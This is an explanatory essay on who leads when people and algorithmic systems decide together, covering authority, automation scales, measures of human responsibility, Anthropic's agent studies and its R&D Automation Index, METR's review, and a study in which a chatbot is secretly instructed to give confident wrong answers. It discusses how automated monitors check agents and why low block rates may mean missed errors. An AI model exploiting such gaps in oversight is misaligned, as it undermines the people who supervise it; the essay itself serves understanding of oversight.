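# Who leads when people and machines decide together, and what this means for political and economic institutions

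## What does it mean to control a decision that a person and a machine make together?

A joint decision is one to which both a person and an algorithmic system contribute. An algorithmic system is software that scores, recommends, decides or acts, whether it follows fixed rules or patterns learned from data. Such decisions are now routine. Public agencies use software to assess eligibility for benefits, hospitals to support diagnoses, employers to recruit and lenders to approve credit. More recently, software has moved from advising to acting through AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them carry out actions over several steps, such as running code, sending messages or paying a bill.

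Handing a task to another party in this way is delegation, and the person or body the delegate works for is the principal. The principal often makes the final decision. According to The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, the pull towards requiring a human to make the final decision is stronger in riskier settings. Its example is Amazon, which reportedly requires junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's sign-off on changes they made with AI. Whether making the final decision amounts to control depends on what happened before it and on what anyone can still undo afterwards.

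In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim for housing support. Her screen shows the claimant's details and a fraud score of 82 out of 100. She can grant the claim, refuse it or send it to an investigator, and the letter to the claimant will carry her name.

### Four stages of one decision

Early attempts to describe how people and machines share a decision used a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, written for the remote control of undersea vehicles, ran from the human doing everything to the machine doing everything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead used a separate scale for each of four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

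In the benefits office, the software gathers payroll records, the address register and the claimant's earlier applications, while the caseworker gathers what the claimant tells her on the phone. The software analyses its records and produces the 82. The caseworker then chooses, and the payment system carries out her choice by releasing or blocking the money overnight. So the software leads in analysis, the caseworker leads in choice, and they share the gathering.

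Another office could reverse this. The caseworker visits the claimant at home, checks the lease, sorts out confused payslips and types her findings into a form. The software applies the eligibility rules and returns "refuse", and she telephones the claimant with the news. She has done nearly all the visible work, but the software has made the choice. Rating each office only by how automated it is would miss this difference, since both might land near the middle of the ladder.

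The stages do not matter equally, though, because the earlier ones constrain the later ones. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe a person who receives all information about an event through a system, has no independent source, and acts when the system indicates that action is needed. That person makes the choice but has almost nothing to base it on except what the system provides. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the recommendation a user sees is often the end of a series of intermediate steps and decisions the system has already made, including which data are relevant. By the time the caseworker reads 82, the system's designers have already settled whether irregular earnings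 count as suspicious, and she may never learn that anyone made that decision.

The four stages also don't always happen just once or in order. A caseworker who sees a high score and then pulls up a bank statement has gone back from analysis to gathering information, and an AI agent may go through all four stages dozens of times in one task. The stages are still a good way to find where each party takes part in a joint decision.

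### The right to choose and control over the choice

People were in the caseworker's position before computers existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over which choice is made, whoever holds the right. In its examples, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and executives often rubber-stamp projects proposed by the company's divisions. Similarly, a country's president in practice controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

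Formal and real authority can lie with different people because one knows more than the other. A principal with formal authority can always reverse her subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because overruling him without that knowledge risks picking something worse. So she endorses his proposal, and he has real authority without any right to decide. In Aghion and Tirole's economic model of this, a principal with too many matters to learn about each also ends up endorsing projects that serve her badly.

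Much of this argument also applies when a fraud score replaces the subordinate. The caseworker may override the score, but she cannot see the thousands of past claims behind it, and rejecting it feels like guessing. One difference is that Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has interests of his own, such as career prospects or an easier workload, whereas a score has none. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, trace the authority of machine outputs to delegation and organisational rules, which can confer it even though the system does not understand its role. An office that requires a written justification for every override but none for agreement gives the score authority that no property of the software explains.

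Any interests the system serves are those of the people who built or bought it. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes three levels of control when an organisation takes advice from a commercial language model (an AI system that produces text). The vendor fixes the model's values in training, the organisation configures prompts and workflows, and the user asks questions and applies judgement. The organisation and the user can change the model's recommendations only within the range the vendor left open. Control over a purchased fraud score would divide similarly, with the supplier picking the variables, the agency setting the cut-off for "high risk" and the caseworker reading the result. The agency may have more leverage than Park's firms, because it can write its requirements into the contract before anyone builds the model.

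### Menus, order and defaults

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) observe in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives other people see can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. This is a form of real authority. They write about research teams, but the mechanism is general, and it appears in three forms on the caseworker's screen.

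One way to control a joint decision is to select the options the person sees first. Suppose a caseworker's screen offers "refuse" and "refer to investigator" whenever a claim's score passes 80, and hides "grant" behind a second menu. Fewer caseworkers will grant the claim, even though no rule forbids it.

The order of cases matters when a caseworker lacks time to examine them all. Suppose sixty claims arrive each day, she can examine twenty, and the office pays the rest without a check. If the software sorts the queue by score, she still decides every case she opens, but the sorting rule determines which twenty families face questions.

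The default is whatever happens if the person deciding does nothing. If a box marked "suspend payment pending review" is already ticked, doing nothing suspends the payment. Park lists framing and default-setting among the ways an AI system can steer decisions apart from the substance of its advice, and concludes that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off.

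AI agents often draw up the options that people choose from. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, examined 500,000 completed turns of work by the company's programming agent, Claude Code. The most common reason the agent stopped, at 35 per cent of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. Anthropic used its own model to sort the reasons into categories. When an agent stops in this way, the person makes the choice, but from alternatives the agent has already prepared.

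In 2017 Durham Constabulary in England introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool, and it cites observers who saw the scores guiding decisions on whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme. The EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. But frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of automation bias, because an officer who would have reached the same view without the tool would also have agreed with it.

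### In the loop, on the loop, or setting the goals

Designers and regulators usually describe a person's role in a joint decision in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as when a caseworker confirms every refusal. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can step in. The software might suspend every claim that scores above 90, while the caseworker watches a list of suspensions and restores any that look wrong. A person can also be further removed and only set goals. An office manager tells the software to keep overpayments below a certain share of spending, and the software picks the cut-off, the cases and the letters. Douer and Meyer's term "supervisory control" combines the last two roles, since the supervisor sets high-level goals, monitors, and intervenes only if necessary.

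Assessment schemes also grade AI applications by how far they can act without human control. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) starts with applications that cannot take further action without the user's confirmation. Higher levels include applications whose decisions the user can correct, override or compensate for afterwards, and the guideline calls the top level "human-out-of-the-loop".

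Having a person in the loop differs from having one on the loop in what happens when that person does nothing. A person in the loop must approve a refusal before it takes effect, whereas a suspension overseen by a person on the loop stands unless they intervene, so a family can go without money because nobody looked at a list that afternoon.

Being in the loop does not guarantee control, however. Zheng and colleagues count human approval as substantive only if the person approving can see the evidence and the objections to it, ask for more checks, and actually overrule the recommendation or pass it to someone higher up. Otherwise, they warn, approval may become a formality. Wagner and colleagues (2025) add that the person's time, decision options and data also matter. A caseworker who must clear 200 refusals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. She is in the loop for all of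 them, but a colleague who monitors automatic suspensions and investigates five thoroughly may well change more outcomes.

People also move between these positions as they gain experience. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch on automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure had passed 40 per cent. Over a similar span, interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among beginners to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving steps to watching and intervening. That is plausible, though the company was studying its own product, and the people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others at the start.

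### A scale for AI agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed a scale based on the user's role. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement, and treat it as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has low autonomy, while one that can only do arithmetic but runs unsupervised all day may have a lot. The table lists the scale's user roles and controls, with example tasks from the benefits office.

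| Level | User's role | What the agent might do with a claim | Control left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Fetches a record or drafts a letter on request | Runs the whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Checks documents while the caseworker interviews the claimant | Edits the plan and the output; can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and runs the whole check, asking for her views along the way | Can pause it and request changes; may have no means of taking over |
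| 4 | Approver | Works the claim through to a proposed refusal | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Decides the claim and sends the letter | Reads the logs; has an emergency off-switch |

Between level 3 and level 4, control over the options passes from the user to the agent. In Feng and colleagues' running example, an agent writes a research report. The level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, while the level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks the user only to confirm it.

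The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, has already adopted Feng and colleagues' scale and requires stricter governance at each higher level. There are several such scales, and their level numbers are not equivalent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, also covers a scale by Morris and colleagues whose labels describe the AI's role. Level 2 on that scale is "AI as a consultant", a system that does substantive work only when a human calls on it. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the human is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative.

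Feng and colleagues also define a user as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If an intake chatbot calls on a document-checking agent and approves its findings, the checker is at level 4 even though no person has seen the file. A low level doesn't show that the person leads either. A level 1 assistant that supplies every record the caseworker reads could shape her decision more than a level 4 agent whose proposals she examines closely. The scale grades how much involvement the developers designed in. It doesn't measure how much the person influenced a particular outcome.

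### Three questions about control

"Who is in control?" combines three questions that can have different answers in the same case: who has the right to decide, whose contribution determined the result, and who can stop or reverse it.

Formal authority is the right to decide. Law, contract or office rules confer it, so one can usually look it up. It can also be divided. Zheng and colleagues list permissions to propose, recommend, execute, approve, redirect, stop, reassign and escalate, any of which may belong to a different party. They note that an AI agent acting as a critic may find a flaw in the work without having authority to halt it.

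Causal responsibility is the share of an outcome that a party's own contribution determined, as distinct from blame or legal liability. Douer and Meyer have developed a way to measure it, and they give several reasons why a person's share can be smaller than her official role suggests. She may lack the authority her duties require, or the system may be too opaque for her to use the authority she has. Even if she is free to override every output, she may barely change the distribution of results if there are few occasions when her judgement would be better than the system's. Working out whose contribution made the difference in the caseworker's decision means asking what she would have done without the score, and what the score would have led to without her.

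Someone with neither the right to make a decision nor any part in making it can still have the power to stop or reverse it. An appeal tribunal can reverse the refusal of a claim. A technician who can take the scoring software offline can stop further scoring, but that does not reverse decisions already made. Similarly, Feng and colleagues' level 5 user can shut the agent down but cannot recall letters already sent by doing so.

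After a software update, each of the three questions can have a different answer. Suppose the supplier updates the model and scores for self-employed claimants rise by fifteen points. The caseworker still has the right to decide each claim, but the supplier's update changes the outcome of many of them. Only the agency's contract manager can order the supplier to restore the old version, and she may not hear of the change for weeks.

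The power to reverse a decision is less useful when the decision has already had effects that cannot be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Its own model rated the actions one at a time, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy. A benefits office can change a refusal in its database just as easily, but if the appeal takes four months, the claimant may have lost their flat by then.

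## How can one measure who leads, and what do the measures show?

The rules state who has the right to make a joint decision, but finding out whose contribution determined the result takes data. The easiest data for an office to collect are override rates. An override is a person's decision to depart from what the system recommended or did, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that people override.

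### Why override rates mislead

An override rate alone doesn't show how well people supervise a machine. Suppose the fraud software in the benefits office recommends granting or refusing each of 1,000 claims in a month, and the caseworkers override 20 of its recommendations. That 2 per cent rate could mean that the caseworkers have stopped thinking or that the software is excellent. If the software was wrong about exactly 20 claims and the caseworkers caught all 20, they supervised it perfectly. If they instead picked their 20 overrides at random, they probably caught none of its errors and added about 20 of their own.

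A high rate is just as hard to interpret, since the software may be poor or the caseworkers may overrate their own judgement. The rate also depends on the mix of cases, because software and caseworkers tend to agree on straightforward claims whoever leads. Some agreement is due to chance. If the software refused 20 per cent of claims at random and a caseworker independently did the same, they would still agree on about 68 per cent of claims.

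Interpreting the rate also requires knowing which recommendations were right and what the caseworkers would have decided without them. The office may never learn which recommendations were right, because it finds out about a wrongly refused family only if the family appeals. It can learn what caseworkers would have decided by asking them to commit to an answer before they see the recommendation.

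### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study how people take advice do exactly this. They ask for a first estimate, show the advice and then ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the distance the person moved, divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the caseworker estimates that the office overpaid a claimant by £100. The software puts the overpayment at £140, and she settles on £130. She has moved £30 of the £40 between her estimate and the software's, so the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her own estimate and 1 if she had adopted the software's.

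Unlike an override rate, this separates influence from agreement. A caseworker whose first estimate was already £140 agrees with the software but was not influenced by it. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so the case drops out of the calculation. Near-agreement can also distort the result. If her first estimate is £139 and she raises it to £144 after rereading the file, the formula gives a weight of 5, although the software hardly affected her. Researchers often discard such cases or limit the values to between 0 and 1.

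Whether 0.75 is too high depends on how accurate she and the software are. If the software's estimates are usually much closer to the truth than hers, she should move most of the way. If the two are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, she should move halfway. We can therefore tell from a weight of advice that someone deferred too much only if we know the ideal weight.

In practice, the bigger obstacle is that an office has to record the caseworker's first estimate before the software's estimate appears, and many screens show it as soon as she opens the claim. The software may have influenced even a first estimate recorded in time. If it fetched the payroll records and missed a sick-pay slip, it affected her £100 before she saw its £140.

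### The share that the flag does not settle

Refusing or granting a claim is also not a matter of degree, so there is no distance to measure. Douer and Meyer, whose measure of causal responsibility suits yes-or-no decisions, work instead from a record of what the system put out and what the person then did. Their formula is:

Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the person's action, Y is the system's output and H is entropy, a measure of how hard an outcome is to predict. For an outcome with two possibilities, of probability p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities. A caseworker who refuses 20 per cent of claims is easier to predict, since guessing "grant" every time would be right four times in five, and her decisions have an entropy of 0.72 bits. If she refused 1 per cent, the entropy would be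 0.08 bits, and if she never refused, it would be zero.

H(X) is an observer's uncertainty about her decision when the observer knows only how often she refuses. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer also sees the software's output for each claim. The ratio H(X|Y)/H(X) is the fraction of uncertainty that remains, which Douer and Meyer treat as the person's unique contribution. It is 0 when the output makes her decisions perfectly predictable and 1 when the output does not help predict them.

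The numerator, H(X|Y), also equals H(X,Y) minus H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about both variables together. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) prints this expansion with H(X) in place of H(Y). This appears to be a misprint, since their original paper on the model uses H(Y). The misprinted version measures how unpredictable the software is to someone who knows what the caseworker did.

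Suppose the software flags 20 per cent of files, and the caseworker refuses 95 per cent of flagged claims and 1 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 claims, she refuses 190 of the 200 flagged and 8 of the 800 unflagged, or 198 in total, which gives an H(X) of 0.718 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 0.286 bits for a flagged claim and 0.081 bits for an unflagged one. Weighting these by 20 and 80 per cent gives an H(X|Y) of 0.122 bits, which is about 17 per cent of H(X).

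Now suppose she refuses 60 per cent of flagged claims and 10 per cent of the others. She turns down 200 claims in 1,000, almost the same number as before. But the flag is now much less useful for predicting her decisions, leaving 0.569 of the original 0.722 bits of uncertainty, or about 79 per cent. She still agrees with the software on 84 per cent of claims, and an auditor who saw only that figure might think she simply follows it.

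The answer depends on what one counts as the software's output. Douer and Meyer's general formula counts everything the system contributes, including the information it gathered and its analysis. The formula can be simplified to count the flag alone only if the person's other information reaches her independently. If the caseworker reads payroll records that the software selected, a calculation based on the flag alone will credit her with some choices that resulted from that selection.

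### Two laboratory experiments

The formula works on any record of decisions, but Douer and Meyer also use it to predict what share a person ought to have. The prediction assumes a perfectly rational person who knows how accurate the system is. It depends mainly on sensitivity, which is how well the person and the system can each tell the cases apart. In one worked example, the person's predicted share falls below 20 per cent once the system is more than twice as sensitive as the person. When the two are equally sensitive, the person's share is 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because a poor system adds little to a decision.

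To find out whether real people behave this way, Douer and Meyer asked 60 students in Tel Aviv to act as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths of the two groups overlapped. A light beside the rectangle showed red if a classification system labeled the item defective and green if it labeled the item intact. Four items in ten were defective. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

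For half the students, the two groups of rectangles overlapped heavily, so these students could sort only about 69 per cent of items correctly on their own. For the other half, the groups were further apart, and students could sort about 87 per cent correctly. Every student sorted 100 items with a light that was right 69 per cent of the time and another 100 with one that was right 87 per cent of the time. The first 50 items with each light were practice.

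In a second experiment, 30 more students had the harder rectangles and two equally sensitive lights. One light used the cut-off that suited the students' scoring scheme, and the other used a far more cautious one. The cautious light missed only 0.4 per cent of defective items but turned red for 65 per cent of intact ones, so a red light was right only about half the time.

| Student's own ability | Light | Predicted share | Measured share |
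|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Weaker | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Stronger | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Stronger | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Weaker (second experiment) | Accurate, matching cut-off | 12% | 43% |
| Weaker (second experiment) | Accurate, over-cautious cut-off | 73% | 85% |

The students' shares rose and fell as the model predicted. Better lights reduced them, and the over-cautious light raised them again, although it was just as good at telling the items apart. The last result matters outside the laboratory because the people who set a system's cut-off often have different priorities from those who use it. A caseworker who thinks a fraud score flags people too readily will rely on it less, and she will be right to if she knows how much harm a wrongful refusal does.

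Across the six groups, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. This figure rests on only six averages, and a high correlation shows that predicted and measured shares rise and fall together, but their values can still differ. For the weaker students with the accurate, well-matched light, the predicted share was 12 per cent, but the measured shares were 46 and 43 per cent.

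Those students relied too much on their own reading of the rectangles. Working with the accurate light, they told defective from intact items less well than the light did alone. This helps to explain why a low override rate can be a sign of a good system used sensibly. It also shows that a larger human share is not always better. In other experiments, people have made the opposite mistake and followed wrong advice. The students also had conditions that a benefits office lacks. Most were engineering undergraduates, the task was simple, and they learned after every item whether they had been right.

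Douer and Meyer also asked the students how much they had contributed. Across the same six groups, their ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. But the students' opinion of the light explained more of these ratings than their actual contribution did. A survey that asks caseworkers how much they lead will therefore partly measure what they think of the software.

### What the share leaves out

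The formula measures whether the software's output predicts the person's action, but not why it does or whether the action was good. Five invented caseworkers, all using software that flags 20 per cent of files, illustrate how much the formula's results can differ from any ordinary idea of who is in charge.

| Caseworker | Refuses, flagged | Refuses, unflagged | Agrees with software | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
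| Follows the flag closely | 95% | 1% | 98% | 17% |
| Treats the flag as one clue | 60% | 10% | 84% | 79% |
| Never sees the flag but reaches nearly the same answers | 98% | 0.5% | 99% | 9% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who decides by tossing a coin gets a perfect score, because nothing about the software helps to predict the toss. The caseworker who never sees the flag visits each claimant and checks each lease herself. Her share is still only 9 per cent, because her conclusions happen to match the software's, even though she would have reached them without it. The contrarian who overrides every recommendation scores zero, because anyone who knows the flag can predict his decisions. A caseworker who grants every claim has no score, because H(X) is zero and the ratio is therefore undefined.

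A low share, like a low override rate, can reflect deference or independent competence. The measure is more useful for comparing arrangements than for grading people. If the same caseworkers' share falls from 79 to 17 per cent on similar claims after the office moves the score to the top of the screen, the new layout has probably changed who leads.

It also does not capture a distinction that regulators care about. Douer and Meyer find that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can have the same share, because information passes between person and system in the same way. But their model leaves out time. If a caseworker has too little time to look at each automatic suspension, the two arrangements will differ in the record of what she did but not in the model's prediction.

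The calculation also assumes that the person and the system stay the same while the data accumulate. But a caseworker may learn, tire or come to trust the software, and the supplier may update it. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the result settles. An office could do this before and after each update.

The share is an average over many decisions, so it cannot settle a dispute about any one of them. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading by one man in London. Its chief executive resigned, and an inquiry later found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its risk systems. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning, and propose two further measures for single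 past events.

The first of these compares what the person should have believed given all the information, given only her own, and given only the system's. Her responsibility for the analysis is 0 if her own information would have changed nothing, 1 if the system's would have changed nothing, and 0.5 if both pointed to the same conclusion. For the caseworker who worked everything out for herself, 0.5 is fairer than the 9 per cent in the table. However, an investigator has to reconstruct what each source of information implied at the time, and an office that kept only the final decision won't have the material to do this.

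The other measure assesses how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew. It is 1 for the action with the highest expected value and falls towards 0 for worse actions. The score depends on the scale used for costs and benefits. An action that is 2 points worse than the best one scores 0.14, but if the investigator counts the same stakes in half-points, the gap becomes 4 and the score drops to 0.02. The score can also be high when the choice was almost entirely the system's, because it measures good judgement and not who led.

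### Who decides in a programming session

All of these measures need a single decision or a run of similar ones, but the work of AI agents rarely takes that form. In one afternoon a programmer and an agent might settle what to build, how to test it, which database to use and what to name forty files. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used one of the company's own models to read the records of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, which involved about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

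The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, attributed each one to the user or the agent, and classified it as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions, which Anthropic summarises as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how.

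That summary is fair as an average, but the two kinds of decision are not always separate. Choosing how to store customers' records looks like execution, yet it can determine whether the firm can delete them on request two years later. Every decision also counts equally, whether it concerns a file name or the security of a payment system. Finally, the model assigns each decision to only one party, so when the user picks one of three approaches that the agent drafted, the count leaves out one of their contributions.

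The study also shows why the amount of work an agent does is a poor guide to who leads. The agent took about ten actions per instruction on average. When users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, it still took about eight. When the agent made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, it took about 16, only twice as many, although users had given up much more control.

The agent did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the task. It took about five actions and wrote 600 words per instruction for users the model rated as novices, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. Experts may leave the agent to work alone for longer because they have told it precisely what they want. But the model judged expertise partly by how precisely users framed their directions, and precise directions also make it easier for an agent to keep going, so some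 of the relationship may come from how Anthropic defined expertise.

Anthropic checked parts of this against other data. In more than 90 per cent of the sessions that its model classified as writing or changing code, the product's automatic logs showed changes to code. This supports the model's sorting of sessions by type of work, but not its judgments about who made a decision, which the logs don't record. Anthropic also compared the classifications with those of a stronger model. The two agreed on most sessions, but they may make the same mistakes. People cannot easily check the classifications either, since Anthropic says the sessions may be too long and complex for them to label reliably.

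The 70 per cent figure also excludes non-interactive use, in which no person is present to make decisions. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity. In its Economic Index, which also relies on Claude to classify use, the company reported that collaborative use made up just over half of conversations on its chat site, while automated use dominated the traffic from software that calls its models directly. If the study had covered all use, it would presumably have found that people make a smaller share of decisions.

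### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Researchers can also study agents by counting what people do while the agents work, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 study of approvals and interruptions. Counting these takes less interpretation than attributing decisions, but the company again relied on Claude to judge the reasons for the interruptions and the difficulty of each task.

Those reasons show that not every interruption is an override. Claude attributed 32 per cent of interruptions to users supplying missing technical context or corrections, which looks like taking back the lead. It attributed another 17 per cent to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent to users having received enough help to carry on by themselves. A rising interruption rate, such as the one Anthropic saw as users gained experience, can therefore mean closer supervision, more impatience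 or harder work. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may bring the agent more challenging tasks.

The results also depend on whether one counts per session or per turn. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude rated both the difficulty and the success. This fall is compatible with the rise in interruptions per turn among outside users, because the two results concern different people and use different measures.

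The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that Claude can recognise its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A user who answers every question but never interrupts has real authority only over the decisions the agent brings to her, and the agent's training determines which decisions those are.

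On Anthropic's public programming interface, which other firms use to build their own agents, people took part less as tasks got harder. Claude classified 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, against 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic's staff checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it detected no human involvement, but sometimes reported a person where there was none. Both percentages are therefore upper limits. They include actions where a person only typed the original request as well as those where a person carefully reviewed a change.

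### Rating a company's research

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of a broader measure called the R&D Automation Index. It rates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude carries out. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works fully autonomously).

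The levels between them describe increasing independence. At AL3, "collaborates", AI can do large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from start to finish given a general instruction, while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AL5 would require a system to identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

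In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, including that 26 per cent, so Claude collaborated on roughly two-thirds of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

"Leads" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. At AL4 a person still chooses the task, gives the instruction and supervises. Anthropic's own study of programming sessions would count that person as making planning decisions. So the 26 per cent measures how much of a task Claude can carry through, not the share of the company's research directions it chooses. The company's formal authority over its research has not changed.

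Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from internal records, including staff messages on Slack. These records could make the trend look steeper or flatter than it was. For instance, if staff mention Claude's work more often as it becomes a topic of interest, a model that reads their messages may find more examples of that work. The size of the figure also depends on how one divides research into tasks and how much each task counts. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

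Alongside the index, Anthropic published what amounts to an override rate for its agents, about 30,000 of which were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks their actions before they take effect, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. As with the caseworkers' 2 per cent, the rate could be low because the agents rarely did anything wrong or because the monitor rarely noticed. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. Human attention is also scarce in the company's software development, where The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review by people has become the constraint.

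A company's assessment of its own automation can rest on weak evidence. In an earlier report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, based mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Staff answered this survey, whereas models gave the answers for the September index. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this and relied on its own tests and the public record instead.

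METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey's crucial question, which was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50% chance", and that option did not distinguish people who thought this impossible from people who thought it slightly less likely than not. Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

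METR also noted that the survey's wording referred to abilities "we don't expect to see", and doubted, based on its own research on programmers, that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. The September index avoids some of these problems because it draws on records of work instead of staff forecasts. But it shares the basic problem that the company chose the questions, the evidence and the rater.

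METR's other objection is about the purpose of such measures. It pointed out that research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still set the overall direction. An index that showed people firmly in the lead would be correct about who sets the goals, but it would not show how little time they had to consider each one.

Outside checks are possible but have so far depended on Anthropic's consent. The company could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it allowed publication and removed nothing. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, the company plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. With that access, they could rate a sample of the tasks behind the 26 per cent without Claude's help and publish how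 often their ratings agree with the original ones.

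## When do people correct the machine, and when do they follow it?

Overriding a system improves a joint decision only if the system was wrong, and a benefits office may never find out whether it was. Experimenters can avoid this problem by making the system make errors on purpose.

### A chatbot with planted errors

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants. Everyone answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

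On each question, participants could consult or ignore a chatbot built into the survey, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short, confident explanation either way. Because the experimenters planted the errors, the results are about how people check advice, regardless of how often GPT-4o itself makes mistakes.

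In the first study, 359 people answered questions in a laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. The 238 who could use one got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent right when it was wrong. They opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they opened it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8 per cent of the time.

That last figure is a share of answers, so it does not mean that four people in five follow a faulty chatbot. A separate figure covers all three studies: when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its wrong answer 73.2 per cent of the time. They rejected its answer and got the question right 19.7 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7.1 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call following the chatbot's wrong answer "cognitive surrender", meaning that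 the person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

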